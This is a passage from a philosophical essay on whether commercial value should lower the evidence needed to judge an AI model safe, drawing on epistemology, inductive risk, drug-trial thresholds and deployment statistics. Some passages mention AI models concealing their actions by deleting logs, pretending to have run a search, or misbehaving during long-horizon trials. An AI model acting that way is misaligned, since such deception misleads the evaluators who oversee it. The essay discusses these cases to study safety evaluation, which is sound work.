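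Fantl and McGrath (2019), in *Clarifying Pragmatic Encroachment*, reply that they never held that higher stakes always make knowledge harder. They claim only that some pairs of cases differ in knowledge because the stakes differ. They also deny that relying on a claim just means choosing the act that would be best if the claim were true. A person who relies on a claim can use it as a reason and stop worrying about it. The date of a child's party is not a sensible reason to assume anything about the bank's opening hours.

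This reply weakens the argument that larger benefits can make belief in safety justified. If a launch window closes on Friday, a company may have a good reason to launch, but its engineers would be foolish to treat the deadline as a reason to assume the model is safe. On this understanding of reliance, a reward for release can change what the company should do without making it appropriate to rely on the model's safety. Fantl and McGrath accept that knowledge can return when a danger disappears, such as when the deposit is no longer urgent. A developer could use that version of encroachment by reducing the harm its model might do, but not just by raising the price.

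Another worry is that beliefs would become unstable. Schroeder imagines Sam, who rides a Ferris wheel with a credence of 0.98 that her seatbelt would hold her if she leaned out. A fall from the bottom would be four feet, but a fall from the top would kill her. If the stakes settle what she may believe, she should gain and lose the belief that the seatbelt would hold on every turn, without learning anything new. At the bottom, she would know that she was about to give up a belief she considered true. An assessor's belief could vary in the same way with the company's orders.

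Schroeder's solution is to treat a belief as a standing disposition to rely on something, which makes sense only if the disposition will serve a person well over time. His best example of encroachment is therefore the belief that one has no penicillin allergy. A mistake could be dangerous at any future hospital visit, while taking another antibiotic has little downside. Belief in the safety of a widely used model is similar, because people will rely on it for as long as the model is in use. A launch date is a short-term concern, so it should make little difference to whether that belief is justified.

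He also cites psychological evidence that people tend to keep a belief even after moving to a situation in which others would not form it. An engineer who decides during a small trial that a model is safe may still believe this when the model is about to be released to millions of people, so the company should reconsider whether the model is safe before releasing it.

Purists reject encroachment altogether. They hold that if two people are in equally strong positions with respect to the truth, either both are justified or neither is. A purist can say that Hannah is justified in believing that the bank will be open, but should queue anyway because of the mortgage. *Pragmatic Encroachment and Epistemic Value* defends a similar view, that practical factors can influence inquiry and the formation of beliefs but not the epistemic evaluation of those beliefs. On this view, a valuable launch could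 be a reason to pay for more tests, but not to judge the results more leniently.

Purists have difficulty saying how much evidence justifies belief without mentioning what the belief is for. Biebel quotes the philosopher David Owens, who challenged them to do this. Fantl and McGrath say they reluctantly accept encroachment because they want to keep the ideas that people can rely on what they know and that people can know things without being certain.

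Quanbeck and Worsnip (2025), in *A Permissivist Alternative to Encroachment*, propose a way to accommodate the bank case without making justification depend on money. Liam and Noel, two football fans, both have a credence of 0.9 that Manchester City will beat the bottom team. Liam believes that City will win, while Noel suspends judgement. Quanbeck and Worsnip think that neither makes a mistake, because there is no single correct balance between believing truths and avoiding errors. On their view, when the evidence is strong enough to permit belief but not strong enough to require it, either attitude is reasonable. Practical considerations can help a person choose between the two attitudes, but they do not change how much evidence is needed to permit or require belief.

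Quanbeck and Worsnip argue that their permissivist view avoids a problem about bribes. Defenders of encroachment usually want Hannah's mortgage to affect justification and a bribe not to, but Worsnip has argued that none of their principles separates the two in every case. On the permissivist view, neither affects justification. If a credence of 0.98 falls within the permissive zone, an assessor may reasonably believe that a model is safe or suspend judgement, and the prospect of many deaths would be a strong reason to suspend. A bonus for believing would also seem to count for something, although the deaths should outweigh it. Quanbeck and Worsnip are inclined to exclude credences of 0.5 or below from the zone but don't say exactly where it lies, so the assessor still has to judge whether 0.98 is enough to permit belief in a claim this serious.

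### Acceptance without belief

A person can also act on a claim without believing it. In *An Essay on Belief and Acceptance* (1992), L. Jonathan Cohen described belief as a disposition to feel that something is true, and acceptance as a policy of using it as a premise. People cannot believe at will, but they can choose what to accept. For the length of a trial, a defence lawyer may accept that her client is innocent while believing that he is guilty.

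Michael Bratman, in *Practical Reasoning and Acceptance in a Context* (1992), argued that what a person reasonably accepts can vary with the task. Someone planning building work may assume that every contractor will charge the top of the estimated range, to avoid running out of money. He would use a different figure to bet on the final bill, although his beliefs about the cost would be the same. Bas van Fraassen made the related argument in *The Scientific Image* (1980) that scientists can accept a theory and work with it while believing only that it fits everything observable. A theory's simplicity may be a reason to use it without being a reason to think it true.

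Kelly rejects practical reasons for belief but allows them for suppositions. If a disaster is unlikely but would ruin everyone who had not prepared, it may be rational to suppose, when making plans, that it will happen.

The builder and the disaster planner use acceptance to be cautious. A company that accepts that its model is safe may instead leave out precautions it would need if it were wrong. It can reduce this risk by limiting what it accepts and for what purpose. For example, the sales team might plan on the assumption that the model will pass its tests, while the emergency team assumes that the safeguards will fail. Benefits can be a good reason for the sales team's assumption, but the company shouldn't publish that assumption as a finding.

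### What a company believes

A company's safety finding looks more like acceptance than belief, because a board can adopt a finding by vote, and people can't choose what they believe in that way. Biebel notes that Margaret Gilbert and Raul Hakli have used Cohen's distinction between belief and acceptance to classify the views of groups as acceptance. He takes no side on whether that is right, and argues that group views need justification whatever they are called.

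He compares a group's standards with those of its members. If each juror thinks it 65 per cent likely that a defendant is guilty, that may be enough for each to believe it privately, since little follows from a private belief, but it is not enough for a conviction. The jury can therefore lack a justified belief that every juror has. In the same way, every engineer on a team might be privately convinced that a model is safe while the company lacks the evidence to say so.

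A critic could object that a jury asks whether the evidence meets a legal standard rather than what it believes. Biebel answers that a jury makes up its mind by applying the standard. The critic's description is still useful for safety findings, because a team's claim that the evidence meets a published standard is true or false regardless of what the company hopes to earn. Commercial reasons may then influence whether executives accept the finding as a basis for release.

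The philosopher Jennifer Lackey argues that a group is justified in believing something only if a significant percentage of the members who matter are justified in believing it. On this view, a company could not be justified in believing that its model is safe if nearly all its safety engineers had good reason to doubt it.

Lackey also asks what would stop a group from setting its standards of evidence to suit its interests. The tobacco company Philip Morris stood to lose a great deal of money if smoking was dangerous. If financial stakes raise the standard of evidence, the company might have been justified in withholding belief long after scientists had shown the danger. Biebel replies that the stakes include the smokers' lives, which matter far more than the company's profits. A firm that is unsure whether its product is safe should therefore look for more evidence of safety instead of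 selling the product until someone proves it dangerous.

That answer works for tobacco because the harm was large enough to outweigh the profit. But it gives profit some weight, so a developer with a very valuable product and a less obvious danger could claim that the value outweighs the danger. Evidentialists give Lackey a simpler answer, since they hold that the company's profits were never relevant to whether smoking was dangerous.

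### What an assessor may write

Suppose an assessor's evidence supports a credence of 0.98 that a model will cause no catastrophe in its first year. Under each position, she may report that figure. The positions differ on what she may add and how benefits may influence what she adds.

| Position | What benefits may influence | What the assessor may add |
|---|---|---|
| Evidentialism (Kelly, Shah) | Which questions to investigate | "The evidence meets the standard we published", if it does |
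| Pragmatism (Rinard) | Whether to hold the belief | "I believe that the model is safe", if believing it does the most good |
| Encroachment (Fantl and McGrath) | Whether the evidence is enough to justify belief | "We are justified in relying on the model's safety for this use", if the stakes allow it |
| Permissivism (Quanbeck and Worsnip) | Whether to believe or suspend judgement when the evidence permits both | "The evidence permits belief but does not require it" |
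| Acceptance (Cohen, Bratman, van Fraassen) | What to assume for a particular purpose | "We are assuming that the model is safe for the purpose of this plan" |

The pragmatist's statement "I believe that the model is safe" is the most likely to mislead, because readers of a safety report will take it as a summary of the evidence. An assessor who holds the belief partly for its benefits would have to tell them so.

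If the stakes affect whether a belief is justified, a statement that a system is safe can mislead a reader whose stakes are different. Biebel describes two companies that consider buying the same cable because the maker's own tests found that it can withstand more than 5,000 pounds of force. One will use the cable to tie crates of fertiliser to lorries, and the other to hold window cleaners hundreds of feet above the street. He argues that the first company is justified in believing the figure but the second isn't, because a mistake could kill its window cleaners. If he is right, a hospital can't rely on a developer's finding that a model is safe for drafting emails. It needs the test results, and how probable they make it that the model is safe, to judge whether the evidence is good enough for its patients.

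## How benefits change the amount of evidence required

Philosophers of science use the term "inductive risk" for the risk of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis when the evidence is inconclusive. Accepting that a dangerous system is safe causes harm, but benefits matter too, because rejecting the claim that a safe system is safe loses the good it would have done. This argument is about when to accept a claim, so it does not depend on pragmatic encroachment, the view that high stakes can make a belief unjustified.

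### Poisons and belt buckles

The classic version of the argument is in Rudner's *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953). Scientists accept and reject hypotheses as part of their work, but evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis. They therefore have to decide when the evidence is strong enough, which depends on how bad a mistake would be. We would want much stronger evidence to accept that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient than to accept that a batch of machine-stamped belt buckles has no defects. Rudner concluded that scientists make ethical judgements while doing science, not only when choosing what to study.

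Rudner said this judgement is easiest to see in statistics. When no effect exists, a researcher who tests at the 5 per cent level will still wrongly find one one time in twenty. Someone has to choose that level, and Rudner quoted a textbook's admission that there was "nothing sacred" about the usual ones. He also wondered how sure the Manhattan Project scientists had wanted to be that the first atomic bomb would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether they had ever asked themselves the question in that form.

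### Reporting the probability and leaving the rest to others

Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, agreed that accepting a hypothesis would require a value judgement, and concluded that scientists should not accept hypotheses at all. His example is a batch of polio vaccine that may contain live virus. A doctor wants to give it to children and a vet wants to give it to pet monkeys. The evidence might be good enough for the monkeys but not for the children, and the hypothesis "this vaccine is free from active polio virus" does not specify who will receive it. A single decision to accept or reject the hypothesis would therefore be wrong for one of them. Applying the strictest standard to everyone would be wrong for the vet. Jeffrey thought the scientist should instead give both the same probability that the hypothesis is true and let each decide.

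Rudner had anticipated this reply. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is that number, and must have decided that the evidence for it was good enough. Jeffrey answered that scientists should not accept hypotheses about probabilities any more than other hypotheses. He admitted that this was one of the most serious difficulties for his view, and that such difficulties might be fatal to it. He also conceded that science does not look much like his description of it. Physics textbooks, for example, present Maxwell's equations as laws without giving their probability.

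Rudner's answer shows that somebody must decide when an estimate is good enough to report, but it gives no reason to move the estimate in the convenient direction. If an assessor is unsure whether 0.97 or 0.98 is more accurate, high stakes are a reason to spend another month finding out, not to report 0.98 because the product is valuable.

Jeffrey's proposal works less well when advice must be given in words. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, defends Rudner's conclusion for scientists who advise governments, partly because of the form in which they must report their results. Anthropic's risk ratings of "low" and "very low" are an example of such a form. An assessor whose estimate falls near the boundary between them must pick one, and she can reasonably consider which mistake would be worse. She can reduce the harm from a wrong rating by publishing her estimate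 beside it.

### Direct and indirect roles

If values help to decide when evidence is sufficient, something has to stop them from replacing the evidence. The philosopher Isaac Levi wanted scientists to apply the same standards of inference whatever the social consequences. Douglas, in *Values in Science*, rejects this requirement as too restrictive and instead distinguishes two roles that values can play.

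A value plays a direct role when it is itself a reason for a choice, as when a scientist refuses to use a method because it would make monkeys suffer. Douglas has no objection to this, and she also lets values directly influence which projects people pursue and what they do with the results. But when scientists interpret evidence, she allows values only an indirect role, in helping them judge whether the remaining uncertainty is acceptable. If values played a direct role there, a preference for some result would count as a reason to believe it, which would be wishful thinking.

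In one of Douglas's cases, researchers gave rats dioxin, an environmental contaminant, for two years and then examined their livers for cancer. Toxicologists who looked at the same slides disagreed about some of them, and repeating the study with a better method would have cost millions of dollars. Douglas thinks a toxicologist may consider the consequences of each possible error when deciding how sure to be before calling a growth benign or malignant. Wanting dioxin to be harmless is not an acceptable reason to call a growth benign.

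People who evaluate AI models sometimes have to classify ambiguous behavior. Suppose a model deletes a log file during a test, and the evaluators can't tell whether it was concealing its actions or tidying up. It is reasonable for them to count doubtful cases as concealment, because missing a real case would be worse than raising a false alarm. A launch in two weeks would not justify counting them as tidying up.

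Elliott (2013), in *Douglas on Values*, objects that the distinction is ambiguous because it might concern either the logical role a value plays in someone's reasoning or whether the consequences in question are intended. Douglas replies that she mainly means the logical role. As she also discusses, this role is hard to check in practice because other people cannot see scientists' reasoning, and scientists do not always know it themselves. She suggests watching how scientists respond to new evidence. If their conclusion will not change, they either care about one kind of error almost to the exclusion of the other or are using their values in place of evidence, and she thinks outsiders should stop relying on them in both cases. A developer could make this easier to check by writing down, before the tests, which results would change its finding.

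Even in an indirect role, a value can have a large effect if nobody limits its weight. A company that values its product highly enough could set the evidential threshold so low that almost any test results would meet it, even if everyone interpreted those results correctly.

### How much a larger benefit lowers the threshold

The formula from the previous section favours release when the credence in safety, *c*, exceeds H / (H + B), where B is the benefit of releasing a safe system and H is the harm of releasing an unsafe one. Doubling the benefit from 1 to 2, with the harm still at 99, lowers the threshold from 0.99 to 99/101, or about 0.98.

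Doubling the benefit raises the chance of the system being unsafe that the assessor can accept from 1 per cent to almost 2 per cent. The formula is equivalent to requiring that the odds of safety, *c* / (1 − *c*), exceed H / B, so doubling the benefit halves the required odds from 99 to 1 to 49.5 to 1. When harm is much larger than benefit, the chance of disaster that the formula permits grows roughly in proportion to the benefit.

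Using the formula means assuming that harm and benefit can be measured on one scale, and that a small chance of a large loss is no worse than a guaranteed loss with the same expected value. Many people would reject one or both assumptions. British safety regulators reject the first for risks above their upper limit, so they could apply the formula only to risks below it.

### Whose gains and whose losses

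The threshold also depends heavily on whose gains and losses go into it. Suppose a firm gains 10 from releasing a safe model but loses 90 in lawsuits, lost customers and repairs if the model is unsafe. Its threshold is 90/100, or 0.90. If society also gains 10 from a safe model but loses 9,990 from an unsafe one, including the firm's losses, society's threshold is 9,990/10,000, or 0.999.

With a credence of 0.98, the two calculations give opposite answers:

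firm: 0.98 × 10 − 0.02 × 90 = 8

society: 0.98 × 10 − 0.02 × 9,990 = −190.

This can happen without anyone at the firm deceiving themselves about the danger. Its executives could accept the safety team's figure, follow Douglas's rule exactly, and still release a model that everyone else would want them to hold back. Clifford's shipowner is an extreme case. He had insurance, so losing the ship cost him little, and judging by his own finances alone, he needed hardly any evidence that it was safe.

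The firm could fairly object that society gains more from the product than the firm does, because customers usually gain more from a product than they pay. But at a credence of 0.98, the total benefit would have to exceed about 204 to justify release, more than twenty times the firm's gain, and the firm would have to show that its customers gain that much. Some of its revenue may also be taken from rivals whose products are nearly as good, and that revenue benefits hardly anyone else.

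Making the firm pay for all the harm would raise its threshold to society's. But a firm cannot pay more than it owns, and the worst accidents could cause harm far exceeding that amount. Commercial value is therefore the wrong measure of benefit for setting a dangerous system's threshold, unless the firm also bears the full cost of the harm. Social benefit is a legitimate measure, provided someone has estimated it as carefully as the harm.

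### Testing first

When a company can test a model further, clearing this threshold is not enough to justify releasing it at once. Take a credence of 0.98, a benefit of 1 and a harm of 40. The threshold is 40/41, or about 0.976, so the assessor's credence is high enough for release. The expected value of releasing now is

0.98 × 1 − 0.02 × 40 = 0.18.

Now suppose that a perfect test is available and costs 12 per cent of the benefit. If the model passes, the company releases it. If it fails, the company keeps it in-house and avoids the harm. The expected value of testing first is

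0.98 × 1 − 0.12 = 0.86.

Testing is worth nearly five times as much as immediate release, although release would have been justified if no test had been available. The test removes an expected loss of 0.8, so it is worth running even if it uses up to 80 per cent of the benefit. An executive who says that the model "has cleared the bar" may therefore be correct but still be wrong to launch it before testing.

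Real tests miss some unsafe models. If this test caught only half of them and never failed a safe model, the expected harm would fall from 0.8 to 0.4, and testing first would be worth 0.46. If it also failed one safe model in twenty, testing first would be worth about 0.41. At the assumed cost, a test with no false alarms is worth running if it catches more than 15 per cent of unsafe models. When the possible harm is large, a company may therefore have good reason to run even quite a poor test, and to run more tests as long as each has a fair chance of finding something new.

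Commercial value also has a modest, legitimate role in deciding how much to test. A three-month test may cost the developer three months of sales, and that loss, rather than the product's whole value, should count in deciding whether to run the test.

Under European law, providers of the most advanced general-purpose AI models must evaluate them for systemic risks, but regulators may not demand evaluations whose burden clearly outweighs their benefit. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (Mougan, Morlock et al., 2026) sets out how regulators might judge this. In this framework, the benefit is what an evaluation can reveal about the risk, and the burden includes computing, staff time and interference with the provider's business, weighed against the provider's size. Regulators would also consider how far the provider's constraints are self-inflicted, so a company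 that has promised customers a launch date would find it hard to object that an evaluation would make it miss that date.

Mougan and colleagues suggest starting with cheap tests and moving to expensive ones if the results are unclear or worrying. For the risk that a criminal might use a model to find new flaws in software, a cheap test called HonestCyberEval gives the model the section of code that contains the flaw. Success is only weak evidence of danger, because real attackers get no such help. But a model that clearly fails is unlikely to find flaws without that help, so evaluators may not need the more realistic and costly tests. This assumes that the model performed as well as it can. They say that nobody yet has a good method for measuring how much an evaluation reveals, so regulators will have to use judgement in weighing that against the burden of running it.

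### Drugs for deadly and milder diseases

Medicine provides the best worked example of benefits setting a standard of evidence. A regulator who relies on a clinical trial can approve a drug that does not work or reject one that does. By convention, trial designers limit the chance of approving a useless drug to 2.5 per cent, whatever the disease. Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015), in *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, note that medicine adopted such figures from other industries, particularly manufacturing. As a result, the poisons and belt buckles in Rudner's example would be held to much the same standard.

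They calculated what the standard should be for 25 of the leading causes of early death in the United States. First they measured the harm from each error in lost health rather than money. They used national statistics to score each disease's severity from 0 (no loss of health) to 1 (death), given the treatments already available. Pancreatic cancer scored 0.71 and prostate cancer 0.05. The side effects of medical treatment in general scored 0.07, which they used as the harm from taking a useless drug. They also counted harm during the trial, both to volunteers who receive a useless drug and to all the patients who wait for a good one. Then, assuming an even chance that a drug works, they found the trial size and pass mark that together minimised the expected harm.

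| Disease | Severity | Patients in each half of the trial | Best chance of approving a useless drug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.71 | 1,027 | 27.9% |
| Cirrhosis of the liver | 0.49 | 1,300 | 16.6% |
| Hypertensive heart disease | 0.27 | 1,633 | 8.1% |
| Diabetes | 0.05 | 2,387 | 1.3% |
| Prostate cancer | 0.05 | 2,414 | 1.2% |

In the published version of their study, Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019) give threshold ranges of 23.9 to 27.8 per cent for pancreatic cancer and 1.2 to 1.5 per cent for prostate cancer. On these figures, the usual 2.5 per cent threshold is much too strict for pancreatic cancer and not strict enough for prostate cancer.

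The 27.9 per cent error rate is the chance that a useless drug will be approved. The share of approved drugs that are useless would be lower, at about 22 per cent if each drug had an even chance of working. The threshold formula explains why patients might accept this error rate. If the harm from approving a useless drug is 0.07 and the harm from rejecting a good one is 0.71, approval does more good than harm whenever the chance that the drug works is above 0.07/0.78, or about 9 per cent. For prostate cancer, the harm from rejecting a good drug is only 0.05, so the threshold is 0.07/0.12, or about 58 per cent.

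These calculations do not include the drug company's revenue. Two drugs with the same effects on health would need the same evidence even if one were expected to earn a hundred times as much per patient. Montazerhodjat and Lo suggest that a board of patients could advise the FDA on how harmful each kind of error is. They would also allow doctors and drug company executives on the board, which might let commercial interests influence its advice, but FDA officials would still decide every approval so that no one party could exploit the system.

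The method is sensitive to its starting assumptions. If, before the trial, pancreatic cancer drugs were assumed to have a 60 per cent chance of working instead of 50, the best error rate would rise from 27.9 to 51.2 per cent. Whoever chooses that probability could therefore nearly double the error rate by being slightly more optimistic. A regulator that sees every company's results is better placed to choose it than a company hoping to sell one drug.

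The FDA has moved towards Bayesian methods, which combine trial results with earlier evidence to estimate how likely a drug is to work. The agency published guidance on them for devices in 2010 but only recently for drugs, according to Undark's *Why the FDA Is Embracing Old Math for New Drugs* (2026). Using these methods is not the same as letting the severity of a disease set the standard, because a statistician can analyse a trial with them and still hold every drug to the old error rate. A blog post, *fda guidance on bayesian clinical trials* (2026), notes with some disappointment that the draft guidance's first approach to setting a trial's criteria for success is to calibrate them to that error rate.

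An AI developer could use the same method but not the same numbers. The cancer patients who would be at risk from a bad drug are also the ones who would benefit from a good one, and a bad drug harms only the people who take it, which limits H. Hospitals have also counted deaths and disabilities for decades, whereas nobody has a figure like 0.07 for the harm done by an unsafe model.

### When the harm has no obvious limit

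The philosopher Huw Price (2023) argues in *Big Bang, Low Bar* that the more disastrous a possible failure is, the less probable it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. He was answering an editorial in the journal *Nature* that urged people to stop talking about AI doomsday and attend to the harm AI does today. Price objected that people who dismiss such a risk need to be extremely sure they are right, whereas people who raise it do not, and that the editors had not shown nearly that much certainty. He did not claim to know how likely doomsday was.

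The threshold formula supports his conclusion. If the benefit is 1 and the harm is a million, an assessor can accept only about a one-in-a-million chance that the system is unsafe. Price estimates that commercial aviation has roughly one serious accident in every 10 million flights. He offers this rate as a very crude upper limit on the acceptable risk from AI that could threaten the human species.

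One objection is that the principle would forbid almost anything, since someone can always imagine a catastrophe large enough to outweigh its tiny probability. Philosophers call this Pascal's mugging. Price thinks the worry is reasonable and that any practical answer must rely on the expertise of the people raising the alarm. He adds that it does not apply to AI, because the probabilities that leading researchers suggest are far from tiny. That answer works better for AI development as a whole than for the release of a particular model, where the probability may be tiny. The objection is also weaker because his principle is about which risks to take seriously, and a low bar for investigating a danger is compatible with a higher bar for banning the activity.

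The threshold depends on the ratio of benefits to harms, so it stays the same if both are a million times larger. A developer might therefore also reply that the benefits of AI could be as enormous as the harms, but this leaves out the option of waiting. A cure for cancer that arrives a year late keeps most of its value, though not for the people who die that year, while a catastrophe that kills everyone cannot be reversed.

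### When the safety argument itself may be wrong

Thresholds of one in a million create a further difficulty, because few arguments are that reliable. With the safety case that an assessor was 90 per cent sure of, nearly all the risk came from the chance that its argument was mistaken. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, give the general formula. If X is the catastrophe and A is the claim that the argument is sound, then

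P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

In their example, a report puts the chance of catastrophe at one in a billion. Its argument looks very solid, with only one chance in a thousand of a serious flaw, and even if it is flawed, the chance of catastrophe is only one in a thousand. The total is then

0.000000001 × 0.999 + 0.001 × 0.001 ≈ 0.000001,

or just over one in a million, a thousand times the figure in the report.

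The chance that the report has a serious flaw is probably higher than one in a thousand. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between one in a thousand and one in a hundred biomedical papers if all of them were scrutinized as closely as papers in the top journals, and many flawed papers are never retracted. Physicists have also made serious mistakes when the stakes were high. The 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test produced an explosion of 15 megatons instead of the expected 4 to 8 because its designers had ignored a reaction involving one form of lithium, and the fallout killed a Japanese fisherman.

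Their closest parallel to an AI safety case is the safety report for a particle collider at Brookhaven in New York. Some people feared that the collider might produce "strange matter" that would turn the whole Earth into strange matter too. Physicists argued that if this could happen, natural collisions in space would already have destroyed stars, and they put the risk below two in a billion per year. The collider had been running for five years when Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed a gap in the argument. People can only observe a universe in which their planet has survived, so our survival is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. When they corrected for this, the estimated risk was even lower, so the original conclusion was right despite the flaw in the argument.

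Doubt about an argument counts against safety when the reported risk is very small, even though the argument could be wrong in either direction. If the reported risk is one in a billion, the true risk could be much higher but only slightly lower. No argument is perfect, but an activity can still pass. Ord and colleagues argue that a second, independent argument reduces the doubt, because both would have to fail.

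The size of that reduction affects what kind of evidence a developer should collect. Suppose that, given the benefits, an assessor can accept a one in 10 million chance of catastrophe. The report's figure of one in a billion is well below that limit, but the corrected figure of one in a million is ten times too high. If further tests within the same argument cut the report's figure to one in 100 billion, the total would still be about one in a million, because nearly all of it comes from the chance that the argument is flawed. A second argument, independent of the first and just as reliable, would bring the total down to about two in a billion. To justify release on the first argument alone, the benefit would have to be slightly more than ten times as large.

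These calculations need the probability of catastrophe if the argument is flawed, and Ord and colleagues concede that nobody has much idea what that probability is for a collider. An assessor who hopes for a launch could make almost any model pass by choosing a low value. Jeffrey's advice to report a single probability is hardest to follow here, and it would be more honest to give a range with the reasons for each end. It is also easy to overstate how independent two arguments or teams are. Arguments that rely on the same tests can fail together, and so can teams that want the same answer. Ord and colleagues say that wanting a particular result is a likely source of bias in risk assessment, and recommend that one team estimate the risk while another tries to show that the danger is real.

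## What commercial success tells an evaluator about safety

Commercial success can also be evidence about safety. Even a strict evidentialist would let it change an assessor's credence if safe systems were more likely than unsafe ones to succeed. Statisticians measure the strength of such evidence with a likelihood ratio, the probability of an observation if one hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the other is true. If an assessor's odds that a model is safe are 9 to 1, and she learns something twice as likely with a safe model as with an unsafe one, her odds should become 18 to 1.

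Sales figures alone are often weak evidence of safety, because a dangerous model might sell just as well as a safe one. Customers buy a model because it writes good code or costs little, and few of them could find out whether it would also help someone make a biological weapon. A billion dollars of revenue should therefore barely change anyone's confidence that it wouldn't. But a product that sells well also builds up a record of use, and the company that sells it risks lawsuits and damage to its reputation. That record and those risks may be better evidence than the revenue.

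### A clean record and the rule of three

In the 1990s, some surgeons reported no deaths in their series of keyhole operations. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) reminded them in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* that this might prove little. Under the statisticians' "rule of three", a complication that has not occurred in *n* patients could still have a probability as high as about 3/*n*, with 95 per cent confidence, provided *n* is more than 30.

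The rule assumes that each use of a product has the same small probability *p* of failure, independently of every other use. The probability of *n* uses without a failure is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This is about 0.05 when *p* is 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. If *p* were larger than 3/*n*, a clean record would occur less than 5 per cent of the time.

A million clean sessions with an AI model are compatible with a failure rate of three in a million, which would mean 3,000 failures in a billion sessions. A popular model can reach a billion sessions quickly. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) notes that deployed models answer billions of queries a day, while safety tests typically contain hundreds or thousands.

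The 3/*n* limit leaves out everything the assessor knew before she saw the record, so it is not a credence. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* recommends combining the record with that earlier knowledge. It also warns against using the upper limit as a cautious estimate, because this can have the opposite effect in later calculations. An assessor could reasonably be more confident in a spelling checker than in an agent that controls a bank's payments, even after a million clean sessions with each.

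A clean record is good evidence about common harms. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how much a test of 520 prompts should change the odds between two hypotheses, one with twice the rate of harmful answers of the other. If the rates are one in 100 and one in 200, a test with no harmful answers divides the odds of the worse hypothesis by almost 14. If they are one in 1,000 and one in 2,000, the same result reduces those odds by less than a quarter. By the same formula, if the rates are one in a million and one in two million, halving the odds takes about 1.4 million prompts with no harmful answers.

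### Rare, delayed and concealed harms

The rule of three assumes that future use will resemble past use and that someone would have noticed any failure. Both assumptions are least plausible for the harms that worry people most. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, point out that a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to appear in a sample of one million. The chance that it would appear is just under 10 per cent.

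Some harms also take time to appear. If a model helps someone plan an attack in March and the attack comes a year later, the company's records for March will show no harm. Other harms never reach the records, since a criminal who uses a model to write fraudulent emails has no reason to report it. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), which is about robots and other AI systems that act in the physical world, lists limited use, cautious operators, incomplete reporting and chance as reasons for an absence of recorded harm.

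The formula can account for incomplete reporting. If only a fraction *s* of failures would be noticed, the upper limit becomes 3/(*n* × *s*). If the company would hear of only one failure in a thousand, its million sessions without a known failure provide only as much evidence as a thousand fully observed ones, and there could still be up to three million failures in a billion sessions. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, relied partly on an absence of public reports when it accepted a low-risk finding by Anthropic. Such an absence is better evidence when the feared problem would be hard to hide.

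Sessions with the same model are not independent of each other. If someone publishes a new way to get round a model's safeguards, thousands of people may use it the same afternoon. Sessions before that day are weak evidence about later ones.

Developers can use their records to forecast failures as well as to check for past ones. Jones and colleagues put the same query to a model many times and measured how often it produced a harmful answer. A query that produces a harmful answer once in a thousand attempts will usually look safe to a tester who tries it once. They used the ten queries with the highest failure rates to extrapolate to the worst queries in a much larger set. When they forecast the risk from 90,000 queries using 900, 86 per cent of their forecasts about misuse came within a factor of ten of the true risk. Such forecasts can also give false comfort, because their main method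 underestimated the danger of the single worst query about a third of the time.

To predict how a new model would behave, Williams and colleagues at OpenAI took real conversations with an earlier model, removed its last reply, and had the new model write one instead. They then counted the misbehaviour in the new replies. When the rate of some misbehaviour later changed by at least half, the method had correctly predicted whether it would rise or fall 84 per cent of the time. Its worst error for GPT-5.4 was in predicting how often the model would use the web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The method predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, and the real rate was 35.2.

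Commercial success helps here because a popular product supplies more conversations to replay, and more recent ones. The OpenAI researchers' predictions were off by an average factor of 2.44 when they used a public collection of older chats, compared with 1.75 when they used the company's own data. But an evaluator who has the conversations learns nothing more from how much customers paid.

### Releasing a system gradually

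If use produces evidence that tests can't, a developer might argue that releasing a system is a way to make it safe, as OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* does. The company expects AI to improve through a series of increasingly useful systems, so it releases each one partly to learn how to make the next one safe, a policy it calls iterative deployment. It had said earlier that people often misused its models in different ways from those it had feared most, and that it could not have learned this from research alone.

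The best recent example comes from OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026). The company gave some employees access to a model that could work on its own for very long periods. The model misbehaved in ways that existing tests had missed, so OpenAI suspended access, built new tests from those failures, improved the model and its monitoring, and then restored limited access. This is strong evidence that use teaches developers things that tests do not. But OpenAI learned this from a small, closely watched internal trial, before any customer had paid for the model. The example therefore supports starting small and being willing to stop, and gives no reason to hurry a public launch.

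The rule of three shows the limits of widening access in steps. Suppose a developer moves to a stage ten times larger whenever a stage ends without a failure. After *n* sessions without a failure, the failure rate could still be as high as 3/*n*, so the next 10*n* sessions could contain about 30 failures. This is true at every stage, whether the developer is moving from a thousand sessions to ten thousand or from a million to ten million. Thirty rude replies are acceptable in return for what the developer learns about the model. But if a single failure could kill thousands of people, no number of stages without a failure is enough to show that the next tenfold step is safe, and the developer needs another argument that the failure cannot happen.

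Lessons from one model may also not apply to the next. OpenAI says what it learns from earlier models is "useful but not definitive" for later ones. A model that can't plan an attack will have a clean record on attacks, but an evaluator can learn almost nothing from that record about a successor that can plan one.

Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, had a different objection to the company's account. According to Fortune (2025), he thought it subtly biased the company towards releasing models unless there was incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. Safety cases instead require the developer to show that a model is safe. Gradual release is compatible with that if the developer has to argue that each new stage is safe, not just report that the last one went well.

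### Liability and reputation

A developer usually knows more about its product than outsiders do. If it would have to pay for any harm, outsiders can infer something about what it knows from its decision to release the product. The firm in the previous section, with 10 to gain and 90 to lose, would release its model only if its credence in safety was above 0.90. An outsider who knows these figures and sees the firm release the model can infer that its credence was at least that high.

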